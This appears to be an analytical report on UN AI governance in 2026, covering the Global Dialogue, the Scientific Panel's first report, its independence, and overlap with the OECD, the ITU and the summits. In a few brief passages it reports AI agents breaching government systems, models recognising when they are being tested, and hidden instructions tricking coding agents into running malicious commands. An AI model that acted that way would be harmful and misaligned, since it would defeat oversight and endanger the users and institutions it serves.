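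It is harder to say what would have happened without the meeting, because governments and companies were already working on child safety. Less than three weeks earlier, G7 leaders had adopted a declaration on protecting minors online, which covered safety by design, age-appropriate chatbots and measures against AI-generated abuse images. OpenAI says its contribution builds on its own earlier call for global standards, and it might well have spent the two million dollars on similar research anyway. The pledge's demand for independent safety testing echoes an earlier UN joint statement on AI and children's rights, according to 5Rights' *Leaders recommit to protecting children’s rights at first UN AI Summit*. The forum deserves more credit for the coalition itself, which gives countries outside the G7 a part in the work.

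The coalition is based on the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which Poirier and Hoffman cite as associated with more child labour. A long list of members therefore shouldn't count as an achievement until some of them change what they do.

### The debates that followed

According to the Center on International Cooperation, speakers raised AI in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's annual General Debate in September 2026, compared with five delegations in September 2022. The Global Dialogue may not have contributed to this increase, since the 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and politicians everywhere have talked more about AI since then. A count of mentions also doesn't show whether speakers took up anything from Geneva, such as the pledge or one of the areas of convergence, which would be a better test of the Dialogue's influence.

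The Security Council held a ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI on 23 September, its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable systems. France called the meeting as Council president. According to the Center on International Cooperation, it came after AI agents had breached government systems and amid growing calls, some from within the industry, to slow development. These events are enough to explain the meeting, and France would probably have called it without the Global Dialogue.

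Guterres returned to the Council on 24 November for a debate on conflict resolution and rapid technological change. He was still asking states to agree on common baselines and shared methods of evaluating risks, almost exactly as he had in Geneva nearly five months earlier. According to Xinhua, he also said that the companies that build AI systems must be held accountable, and that the countries with the greatest AI capabilities carry the greatest responsibility.

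Preparations for New York have to fill that gap quickly. The new chairs took up their role on 16 October, six and a half months before the session. Their predecessors spent about that long on consultations alone, and only had to write a summary at the end. The Center on International Cooperation advises the new chairs to use the Scientific Panel's work to guide the consultations and the structure of the session. According to the United Nations, the session will take place back-to-back with a UN forum on science, technology and innovation for the Sustainable Development Goals. Many of the people in town will therefore have come to talk about development, which may shift the session's focus away from the Panel's work.

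### How supporters and critics judge it

Supporters mostly value the forum for who takes part. The ITU argues that countries with advanced AI industries have shaped most existing rules, while the countries most exposed to the consequences have had the least say. In Geneva, developing countries took part as full participants, not observers. Tanner and colleagues report that several participants at an expert meeting later in July described a "glass-half-full outcome", and that more than one saw the forum as the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape global AI governance. Aneja and Gupta add that the forum brought concerns about concentrated corporate power to governments at a high level, after these had long been confined to grassroots coalitions and academic meetings.

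Some participants at the same expert meeting were more critical, calling the discussion high-level and the path forward unclear, given the change of Secretary-General and the rivalry between major powers. Aneja and Gupta complain that speakers seldom named the companies and governments responsible for the harms they described, and that AI in warfare and domestic surveillance was largely missing. The mandate excludes military uses, which explains the omission of warfare but not of surveillance. Aneja and Gupta also argue that researchers and affected communities have already documented most of these harms, so the shortage is of action, not forums. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the forum's discussion on safe and secure AI, seems to agree that the shortage is of action. *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) argues that we already have a roadmap for addressing the risks.

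Access was also less equal than the invitation suggested. The five civil-society coalitions reported that the meeting did not sufficiently represent women and Indigenous Peoples, and that governments and other participants had few chances to talk directly to each other. They asked the secretariat to help people from the Global South obtain visas, to confirm speakers once they are on the list and to announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead. Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, said in Geneva that discussions of AI governance are disproportionately concentrated there. According to the Global Network Initiative, participants at a side event on human rights found that multilateral AI governance as a whole had created platforms for exchange without making clear how outside contributions shape the outcomes.

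The supporters are right that a small state's minister could speak on equal terms in Geneva and hear what other governments wanted, which was not possible at a G7 summit. The value of this depends on whether governments later let small states influence a decision, and the first meeting had no decision to make. Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including so many governments also makes it harder to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. The critics have the better case on stakeholder access. Their complaints are specific, several groups made them independently, and the organisers could fix most of the problems cheaply.

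### Did it inform, align, commit or check?

There is weak evidence that the forum informed its own chairs. The Scientific Panel had reported that the AI divide comes from unequal capacity to influence the technology's development, not just unequal access to it. Two months later the chairs wrote that countries must build "capacity, not access alone". They may have taken the point from the Panel, but López had made a similar one in her opening remarks, before the Panel presented its report, so the chairs may already have held this view. Convincing evidence would have to come from a government's actions, such as moving money from buying AI tools to training the officials who assess them.

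The most practical idea for aligning national approaches came from Costa Rica, whose science minister co-chaired the safety discussion. It proposed "minimal viable interoperability", which would start with shared terms and comparable classes of risk before the 2027 session, according to the United Nations transcript. Two countries could then keep different laws and still know whether they mean the same thing by a high-risk system. The proposal is small enough to be feasible, and anyone could check its effect by comparing national definitions before and after. If governments adopt it in New York, the forum will have its first plausible claim to have brought national approaches closer together.

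Most commitments were made outside the Dialogue. Seventeen countries joined the children's coalition, but their promise to include children's views is too vague for outsiders to tell when a country has broken it. AI companies made their more notable promises in Paris. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety in November and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the text lacks effective enforcement. Still, these companies signed a safety text four months after Geneva, so a general reluctance to sign does not explain the lack of known signatures on Guterres's pledge. The pledge's stricter terms may explain it, or the French government may have lobbied harder.

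The forum does not verify anything, and Resolution 79/325 gives it no means to do so. Guterres's pledge calls for independent oversight of child-safety tests, but he did not name anyone to carry it out. The measurement tools that OpenAI is helping to fund could make this oversight easier, though parents and regulators may reasonably want some of the money to come from outside the chatbot industry. Aneja and Gupta suggest an approach that does not depend on companies' goodwill, in which the forum could give governments and civil-society groups disclosure requirements, procurement standards and ways of reporting incidents to use at home. For example, a health ministry that refuses to buy an untested system costs the seller revenue, and the UN needs no new power for this to happen.

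## What has the UN's scientific panel added?

The Scientific Panel published a 58-page survey of the evidence on AI five days before the first Global Dialogue. Specialists will have found little new in it about dangerous AI, because the panel does no experiments of its own and the older International AI Safety Report covers much of the same material. The panel has added a broader subject, the involvement of a wider range of countries, and a yearly opportunity to present its findings to every government. Its independence is harder to judge because it has published very little about its members' interests.

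### How the panel is chosen and works

Guterres drew up a list of 40 people after an open call, and the General Assembly approved it as a whole in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations. Paraguay and the United States voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. America's European allies voted in favour, Newsday reports. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that anyone had called a vote. Under a strict consensus rule, either opponent could have blocked the list and left the panel without members.

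The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. According to the United Nations, 19 are women and 21 are men. They serve in a personal capacity until 11 February 2029, and each has promised not to take instructions from any government. In March 2026 they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* introduces both. Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, won the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing. Ressa, a Filipino journalist, won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

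The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must present the Global Dialogue with an annual report that brings together existing research. It can also publish short thematic briefs, and it released the first, on AI agents, in September 2026 (announced in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)). Briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

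The members also wrote the first report quickly, in about a month and a half according to Ressa, and the haste shows in places. In the executive summary, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) credits automated chemistry laboratories with a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery, but in the main text it claims only a tenfold increase in the data they produce, which is a much weaker result. The mistake matters more in the summary because ministers mostly read summaries.

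### What the panel found

In its *Preliminary Report*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sorted its findings into seven domains. The table gives one finding from each.

| Domain | A finding from the July 2026 report |
|---|---|
| AI science and its direction | The length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped to screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease, with an existing care network to treat them |
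| Economy | Employment of young US workers in exposed jobs fell by about 15 per cent relative to others; Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and environment | Hidden instructions tricked widely used coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Extra training can make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and false claims persuade as well as true ones |
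| Culture, personal autonomy and child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images manipulated into sexualised deepfakes |
| Management and governance | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but there is little evidence on how well they work |

Researchers measure the length of a task by the time a human expert would need for it. If the length of task that AI systems can complete doubles every seven months, a system that can complete a four-hour task today would manage a 13-hour task in a year, or a 32-hour task if the doubling takes four months. The panel's chart shows that the doubling time fell from 6.6 months to 4.6 after October 2024, which suggests that the faster end of the range is the better guide.

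Power over AI is concentrated in very few places. In 2025, the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15 per cent, and the rest of the world shared 10 per cent. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable models. The Scientific Panel therefore argues that a country can gain access to AI without gaining practical control over its standards and safeguards. Its best example is machine translation into Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, which has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A hospital there needs someone who can test the system in Tigrinya, and a cheaper subscription would not provide that.

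Some of the report's figures were becoming outdated before it was published. The panel reported that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. At the July launch, Ressa said that the report's numbers ran through May, which in this field "already feels like a while ago", according to the United Nations transcript. An annual report cannot keep up with figures that change this quickly, although its findings on concentration and languages will probably stay current for longer.

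### Evidence that may come too late

The panel's central warning is that governments need evidence to make important decisions about AI, but may get it too late to act. It calls this the evidence dilemma. Developers design most safety tests themselves and choose most of the data they share with governments. Models may also have memorised the answers to published tests, and some can recognise when researchers are testing them. A regulator may therefore learn about a dangerous ability only after the public has access to it.

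The panel describes several ways to shorten the delay, including incident reports, deeper access for outside evaluators and continued measurement after release. It considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

This is a good argument for collecting evidence sooner, but a weaker one for acting on the first results, as one of the panel's own examples shows. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved mathematics practice scores by 48 per cent, but students who had relied on it underperformed when researchers later assessed them. A tutor that gave guided hints improved practice scores by 127 per cent and reduced the later harm. A ministry that had looked only at the practice scores might have bought the chatbot for every school.

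### Why the co-chairs recommend nothing

Guterres opened the launch on 1 July by urging governments not to wait. The co-chairs then explained that they make no recommendations. An Al Jazeera reporter asked why the panel had not proposed an international body to analyse new models before release. Bengio replied that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence, according to the United Nations transcript. Ressa said that staying out of policy makes the report "usable in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

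The panel had little choice but to avoid recommendations, because its mandate requires the report to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". That requirement is sensible. The United Nations University (2025) had also recommended that scientific panels avoid prescriptive policymaking, but added that their work should be directly applicable to decisions. The report offers little that is. The panel could have compared the likely effects of a testing body, a licensing system and voluntary tests without recommending any of them. It says that evidence on the effectiveness of governance instruments is scarce and plans a brief on them, which may be more useful to negotiators than another survey of risks.

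The panel also doesn't quite follow its own rule. It writes that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for talks between developers, states and scientists, and suggests that Guterres's Global Fund for AI may help. These endorsements are mild, but two of them favour projects of the UN, which hosts the panel, and a government that already distrusts the UN will notice this.

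### Should governments approve the text?

Like the Scientific Panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) avoids prescribing policy. IPCC scientists write the reports, but governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, call this the IPCC's sharpest independence problem. But a government that has approved a sentence about rising temperatures cannot easily dismiss it later. No government has approved any part of the Scientific Panel's report, so any government can ignore it without consequence.

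The strongest reason not to copy the IPCC is its slow pace. Its assessment cycles take six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. At the rates the Scientific Panel reports, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete would double ten to eighteen times in six years. But the long cycle allows for extensive review, and even a few more weeks of review might have caught the error about chemistry laboratories.

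The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* suggests a compromise in which an advisory council could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report and change its wording by a two-thirds majority. This would prevent a single member from blocking a finding, but a large enough bloc could still rewrite one that the scientists stand by. The footnotes are the better part of the proposal because governments would have to read the text closely and put their objections on record, without changing what the scientists wrote.

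### Two reports with the same chair

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, commissioned by the countries at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), over 100 experts contributed and had full control of the content, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser.

| | Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
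|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of civilian AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | Climate change |
| Role of governments | Appoint the members | Nominate advisers | Approve the summary line by line |
| Frequency | Yearly, plus briefs | Roughly yearly | Every six to seven years |

The Scientific Panel's report overlaps heavily with the International AI Safety Report on safety, and cites it for several main points, including the evidence dilemma. The same warning appearing in both reports therefore doesn't amount to two independent confirmations.

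The panel adds more on subjects outside the focus of the older International AI Safety Report, such as farming, schools, small languages and health care in poor countries. It also claims to speak to everyone. According to UN figures that the Scientific Panel cites, 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Lack of access to safety research was never their main problem, since they could always download the older report. The UN process gave them a vote on who would write the panel's report and lets them question its authors at the Global Dialogue. The panel has also offered to take on new tasks that member states set. If a group of African governments asked for a brief on medical translation, for example, the panel's universal mandate would lead to a brief that the Bletchley process probably would not produce.

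The panel may also have a political benefit. Its members include Chinese, American, Russian and Iranian experts, so a text they share is harder to dismiss as one country's view, even though none of them speaks for a government. Ressa said that scientists from every region reached the same conclusions from the same evidence, and that differences between nations were not the hardest part of the work.

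### The dispute over independence

Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argue that the panel has not shown its independence from either industry or states. Their most convincing criticism concerns money and interests. The panel names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund founded with wealth made in technology. It does not say how much each gave or on what conditions, and the report includes no declarations of members' interests. The critics stress that this is not evidence of capture. They point out that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the IPCC has a standing committee review confidential ones.

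Such declarations matter because some members work for AI companies. One is a senior director at Google DeepMind and another is a principal research scientist at Microsoft, according to Dawn's *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026). A panel on AI benefits from members who know the industry from inside, but outsiders should be able to find out whether a Google employee helps write the passages on Google's models. The report sets out no rules on when members should step aside.

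Ahmed (2026) reports in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in September, after an investigation found close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The panel had criticised OpenAI's safeguards in its brief a few days earlier, so it doesn't seem to have gone easy on the company there. But one brief proves little, and the UN's admission strengthens the case for full declarations of interest.

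The panel has partly answered the question of its independence from states. It says that it had full discretion over the content and that its supporting editors, all from the United Nations University, answer to it on substance. However, the secretariat is part of the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policy agenda, and several rapporteurs came from agencies with AI programmes, such as the ITU and UNESCO. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, and pooled funding so that no donor can be linked to a particular report. Governments and the UN would need to act on both proposals, but the panel could publish its members' interests itself.

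The critics also object that the panel smoothed over its disagreements, although its mandate is to document them. Ressa called the report "the minimum we all agree on", but according to its disclaimer it reflects only broad consensus, and members are not expected to endorse every point. Readers cannot tell which points were disputed or by how many members. The panel is more open about disagreements in the outside literature. On the economy, it presents both estimates that AI will add less than 1 per cent to productivity over ten years and a scenario in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. Confidence ratings like the IPCC's would help readers see which of the panel's other claims are this uncertain.

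Six of the report's eight headline findings concern matters other than frontier AI and catastrophic risk, such as concentration, unequal benefits, disinformation and human rights. Tucker and colleagues are therefore less persuasive when they say that the report gives those two topics too much prominence. They are right that the panel relies on evidence from developers while warning against developers' self-assessment. This is difficult to avoid while the companies hold the data, but the panel could label the figures that come from companies with a commercial interest.

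Two other critics focus more on substance. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to a definition of AI that hides the people behind it, though he approves of a passage that traces harm to design and deployment decisions. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It*, thinks the UN's plans would worsen the concentration the panel describes. Whether they would depends on whether the Global Fund for AI pays for access to American cloud services or for local testers and language data.

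### From evidence to government decisions

Ressa described governments as the panel's primary audience. For example, a health ministry would be using the panel's work if it cited the errors in Tigrinya when requiring that translation systems be tested in local languages before hospitals buy them.

The panel made it hard for governments to use the report in Geneva. They had five days beforehand to study 58 pages and change a national position, which is very little time, especially for a small delegation. The UN's page for the report has the executive summary in all six official languages but the full text only in English and French, even though the panel criticises AI's neglect of other languages.

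The Scientific Panel says its next annual report will inform the New York session in May 2027. If the report again comes out only days before the session, governments will already have done most of their work on the common understandings. A short brief early in the year would reach them in time, and the planned brief on which governance instruments work would be the most useful one to publish first.

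## How do the UN forums fit with the bodies that already govern AI?

Before the Global Dialogue first met, governments had produced AI principles and a treaty, set up a network of testing institutes and a reporting scheme for companies, and held four summits. They did most of this outside the UN. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) puts the number of AI governance initiatives worldwide at 2,220. The UN oversees hardly any of them. So far the Global Dialogue has duplicated more of this work than it has connected, but it has included many countries that the other bodies left out.

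### Who does what

| Work | A concrete product | Who takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | 47 countries by 2024 |
| Principles | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | UNESCO's 194 member states |
| Company reporting | Reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process | G7 governments run the process; companies report voluntarily |
| Treaty law | Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | 55 countries negotiated it; states outside Europe can join |
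| Testing | Tests of new models before release | A network of safety institutes from ten countries and the EU |
| Technical standards | ITU's F.748.44, on benchmarking AI models; ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation | States, companies and universities at the ITU; national standards bodies at ISO and the IEC |
| Political summits | Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Whoever the host country invites |

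The bodies that govern AI already build on each other without a UN forum to coordinate them. The G7 and the G20 aligned their texts with the OECD principles, according to the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2024), and the network of safety institutes came out of the Seoul summit.

The safety institutes are the most useful bodies for a government worried about a new model, because some of them can examine it and the UN has no such access. The British institute tests frontier models before release under agreements with leading developers, according to CFG's *Submission to the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Tanner and colleagues report that its American counterpart has agreements with five companies.

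The Council of Europe's convention has the most legal force, but treaties take a long time to enter into force. It opened for signature in September 2024. Seventeen months later Schneider (2026), the Swiss ambassador who led the negotiations, still only hoped in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that it would soon enter into force. Political support for the Hiroshima process seems to be weakening. Its reporting framework was updated in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their summit texts in June.

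The summits' focus has changed with each host. Oweke (2026), in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, credits the Bletchley summit with a shared vocabulary for the risks of frontier AI and the Seoul summit with the network of institutes. The focus moved to investment and adoption in Paris in 2025, then to the Global South in Delhi in February 2026. Oweke sees early signs that the next summit, in Geneva in 2027, will return to safety and security, though Schneider said in February that the Swiss had not yet decided. According to Oweke, the summits attracted attention and money but struggled to turn promises into lasting coordination. This is unsurprising, since a new host has little reason to follow up on promises that governments made to the previous one.

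### The seven-country finding

The UN's case for its own forum relies heavily on a count of which countries take part in initiatives outside the UN. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent ones and found that only seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none. The Scientific Panel later cited the figure of 118.

The figure of seven is correct but not very informative. One of the initiatives was a statement by ministers of the G7, which has seven members, so the figure could not have been higher. It is also out of date, because the United Kingdom and the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. Adding that declaration to the list would reduce the figure to five.

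The figure of 118 countries is more informative. Camelli and de Mooij describe these countries as "excluded", which is a little too strong, because states outside the OECD can endorse its principles and several have. The count also leaves out UNESCO, whose Recommendation nearly every country had a chance to shape. But it shows that most governments had no part in writing the texts that the richest countries use.

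It also allows a rough estimate of what the Global Dialogue added. If 118 of the UN's 193 members had joined none of the initiatives, 75 had joined at least one. CADE reports delegations from 163 countries in Geneva, so at least 88 came from outside that group of 75. Apart from the UN's own agencies, no other body in the table had comparable reach. These figures measure only attendance, but these countries would probably not have been present without a UN forum.

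### Connecting: the "Dialogue of Dialogues"

A UN forum can connect the existing bodies, duplicate them or compete with them. The organisers say they want to connect them. Before the Geneva meeting, Tammsaar said that many discussions were under way but that "there is no place where all this would come together", according to ITU's *July in Geneva brings critical global AI conversations*. He wanted a "Dialogue of the dialogues", and the organisers gave almost that name to a 90-minute session on the second afternoon.

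None of the speakers in the UN's *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, an automatic transcript, represented the OECD, the G7, the Council of Europe or a standards organisation. The keynotes came from the President of Iceland, Microsoft's president Brad Smith and a network of digital-rights groups. The panellists were a Namibian minister, the UN official Guy Ryder, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute (which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI) and the director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Ryder suggested that the UN could be "a reference point and a gathering" for processes such as the G7 and the G20, but no speaker could say whether either group wanted this.

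An earlier session that day dealt more directly with existing initiatives. According to UN Web TV's *AI Governance Initiatives & Approaches*, the organisers asked the panellists how the Dialogue could help avoid duplication. The most practical answer came later from Rebecca Finlay, who reported back on the safety discussion. She wanted the UN to link the Scientific Panel's evidence with evidence from the safety institutes and other safety reports. She also passed on a suggestion to match the Scientific Panel's seven working groups to the Dialogue's four clusters. Both steps would take few resources, and governments could see by May 2027 whether anyone had taken them.

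Other hosts do not yet treat the Dialogue as the forum that brings the other processes together. In his February speech, Schneider promised that the Swiss summit would not duplicate existing processes. He listed forums it could build on, including the Internet Governance Forum and AI for Good, but did not mention the Global Dialogue, which was due to meet in Geneva less than five months later.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) makes the best case for using the UN to connect countries' AI rules. It argues that the UN cannot constrain the United States or China but can help other countries develop "translation keys" between their rules. Suppose a small company in Kenya sells software that reads chest X-rays and wants to enter three foreign markets. If each country's regulator requires its own safety test, the company pays three times for much the same information.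 With a common test method, it could pay once, and each regulator could still set its own passing score. Large American companies can afford the duplicate tests, so the saving matters most to their smaller competitors.

Chatham House's comparison of the Dialogue of Dialogues to the World Health Organization and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is less convincing, because both of those bodies can adopt rules for their members and the Global Dialogue cannot. Chatham House also hopes the Global Dialogue will support small coalitions, such as groups of countries that pool computing power. One of its examples is Brazil's national AI plan, which backs 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, but Brazil did not need the Global Dialogue to do this.

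### Duplicating: the same points a year earlier

On 10 July 2025 the ITU held an "AI Governance Dialogue" of its own in Geneva. Al Mesmar and Bouverot (2025) summed it up in ten points in the *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*. A year later, the UN and the chairs of the Global Dialogue repeated several of them.

| ITU's meeting, July 2025 | Global Dialogue, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inclusion "goes beyond access" | Countries need "capacity, not access alone" |
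| "All countries need a seat at the table" | Every country has "a seat at the table of AI" |
| Governance should move from declarations to practice | What is missing is "practical mechanisms" |
| Interoperable policies prevent fragmentation | The UN should help to advance "interoperable approaches" |

The ITU had encouraged some of this by offering the ten points as an input to the Global Dialogue in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Passing ideas on is sensible if the second forum takes them further, for example by getting governments to agree to them. The Global Dialogue did not do this. Both meetings ended with a text that was written by two chairs and not negotiated by any government.

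The OECD saw a similar risk early on. When the UN's advisory body was considering new functions for the UN, OECD (2024) replied that an OECD expert group already scanned for AI risks that cross borders. It suggested that a UN official could join that group, which would have taken far fewer resources than starting a new exercise.

The UN also has to coordinate its own agencies. In Geneva, they presented an enlarged AI Resource Hub, an online directory of their work. UNESCO's representative told delegates that 66 UN entities run 623 initiatives to build countries' AI capacity, and that only 87 of these (14 per cent) involve more than one entity. An initiative run by a single entity does not necessarily duplicate another, since a project on crop disease and one on court records have little reason to merge. But *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* (Richardson, 2026), a participant's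 account, reports that the tools are hard to find and that duplication persists. The directory also lists 508 AI tools and 498 research products but only 152 entries for training and reports on outcomes, although governments had put capacity-building first in the consultations.

A directory makes duplicate projects easier to see, but somebody still has to cancel or merge them. Each agency has its own members, donors and budget, so this is unlikely unless the donors insist.

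### Competing: the precedent of tax

Camelli and de Mooij expect some resistance from governments that have invested in the G7's Hiroshima process and the summits, and compare the situation with international tax. The OECD led negotiations on new rules for where multinational companies pay tax. Many developing countries thought these rules gave them too small a share of the tax, so they turned to the General Assembly, where they have a majority, and began work on a separate UN tax convention that overlaps with the OECD process.

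Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks their experience with the tax rules explains much of the support for a UN forum on AI. These countries found the tax rules painful to correct afterwards, so they want to be involved before the rules on AI become fixed. They see competition with the OECD as part of the forum's purpose.

The comparison with tax is limited, because a tax rule divides a sum of money, so one country's gain is often another's loss. Agreeing on what counts as a serious AI incident doesn't create losers in this way, and on questions like this the UN could use the OECD's existing work. Competition is more likely over money and access to computing power. Groupings led by large powers, such as China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the American-led Pax Silica, already compete more openly.

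### One rule on its way through the system

The ITU's recommendation F.748.44, which ITU members adopted in March 2025, shows how a technical text can become a rule without a treaty. Its backers call it the first international standard for benchmarking foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models.

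The standard falls under an ITU committee, Study Group 21. Governments, companies and universities all take part in such committees, and the ITU has more than 1,000 companies and universities as members. A company that sends engineers to every meeting can therefore influence the text more than a government that sends nobody.

*Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that backers of the standard are turning it into a testing system that they describe as global public infrastructure. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-backed research institute, leads the work. At the AI for Good summit in July 2026, it launched an initiative that asks organisations worldwide to pool their benchmarks and testing capacity. The ITU also started two groups there, one on AI in robots and other physical machines and one on verifying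 the identity of AI agents. Huawei, China Mobile, the French company Thales and the French and Korean governments back the second group.

The next step would be for a regulator or large buyer to require the test. A health ministry could write F.748.44 into its conditions for buying software, and any developer that wanted the contract would then have to follow a text that the ministry may have had no part in writing. Neither Stokel-Walker nor Tanner and colleagues name a regulator or large buyer that has done this, and for now the test's main users seem to be the organisations that promote it.

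Several people at the summit nevertheless argued that the real decisions are made when standards are set. Bilel Jamoussi of the ITU called standards the most practical way to start cooperating. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), said they give companies credibility and access to markets. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs an ITU group on cybersecurity, complained that Western executives no longer know what the ITU is, while Chinese executives have planned and organised. Stokel-Walker adds that the people who write the benchmarks decide what counts as safe.

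This argument has some merit, because a model can score well on a benchmark that tests medical advice only in English and Chinese and still give dangerous answers in Tigrinya. But the people who made the argument in Geneva all work for standards organisations or chair their committees, so they have reason to rate standards highly. Voluntary standards also get most of their force from outside sources, such as laws. European standards bodies approved a first standard this year to support the EU's AI Act, and companies that want to sell in the EU have a strong reason to follow it because it is backed by that law. F.748.44 has no comparable law behind it, so it is too early to say that it is where the rules are really made.

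### The AI for Good Global Commission

The UN system gained another AI body just before the Global Dialogue opened. On 2 July 2026, ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin, Rwanda's President Paul Kagame and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, launched the AI for Good Global Commission. Tanner and colleagues count about 44 members, including leaders of Estonia, Nigeria and Singapore, heads of UN agencies, and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. The Chinese company ZTE also has a seat, but the American and Chinese governments do not.

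The commission cannot make rules. Its task is to expand access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides, and at its first meeting on 8 July it prioritised the 2.2 billion people still offline. The ITU modelled it on the Broadband Commission, which the ITU set up with UNESCO in 2010. Stokel-Walker sees that precedent as a warning, because a quarter of the world's population remains offline after 15 years of advocacy. That figure alone doesn't show whether the Broadband Commission worked, because nobody knows how many people would be offline without it.

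The stronger objection is that the commission has no members from civil society or universities. Signatories of an open letter to Bogdan-Martin raised this, writing that AI governance "cannot be shaped solely by state and corporate perspectives". One of them, Sonia Livingstone, a child-safety expert at the London School of Economics, argues that groups who work with vulnerable people are the first to hear when a system harms those people.

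If the commission's subject is people who are offline, it should include someone who works with them. The ITU could add a few such members without changing the commission's mandate. A defender could reply that civil society already had access to the Global Dialogue that same week, and that a body without powers need not represent everyone. This would be more persuasive if the commission were purely technical, but it brings heads of companies together, under the UN's name, with heads of state who may have to regulate them.

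### One central body or many overlapping ones?

Camelli and de Mooij want the UN to bring the scattered initiatives together in a single Global AI Governance Roadmap. Governments would negotiate one framework text with six annexes, including ones on common tests for frontier models, wider access to computing power and compatibility between national rules. Existing bodies would stay in place, but the roadmap would define which one leads on each issue.

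Overlap between forums is hardest on small states. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, a government that wanted to follow AI diplomacy had to keep up with the G7 summit in France, the Global Dialogue and two ITU events in Geneva, and a large conference in Shanghai. A big foreign ministry can send a different team to each, but a small one may have a single official for all digital matters. Companies can also exploit gaps between different sets of rules by launching products where the rules are weakest.

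Camelli and de Mooij's historical argument is weaker. They write that fields such as climate change, migration and health advanced only when states combined scattered efforts in one framework. Climate change is a poor example, given the weak record of the climate talks. The plan also requires governments to agree on a great deal of text. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said in Geneva that agreement among 193 states is "almost impossible".

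Schneider defends having many bodies by comparing AI to engines, which nobody expects one institution to govern. Over 200 years, countries have built up thousands of norms covering machines, infrastructure, the people who operate them and the people they might injure. He thinks AI is also too broad and too dependent on context for a single institution or instrument.

This is persuasive for most uses of AI. A system that marks school essays and one that steers a tractor need different rules, and the ministries that already deal with schools and tractors should probably write them. But the comparison also supports the other side. As Schneider notes, rules for aircraft are more uniform than rules for cars, because cars mostly stay in one area. States also have a central body for aviation, ICAO. A frontier model is more like an aircraft, since its developer can offer it in a hundred countries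 on the same day.

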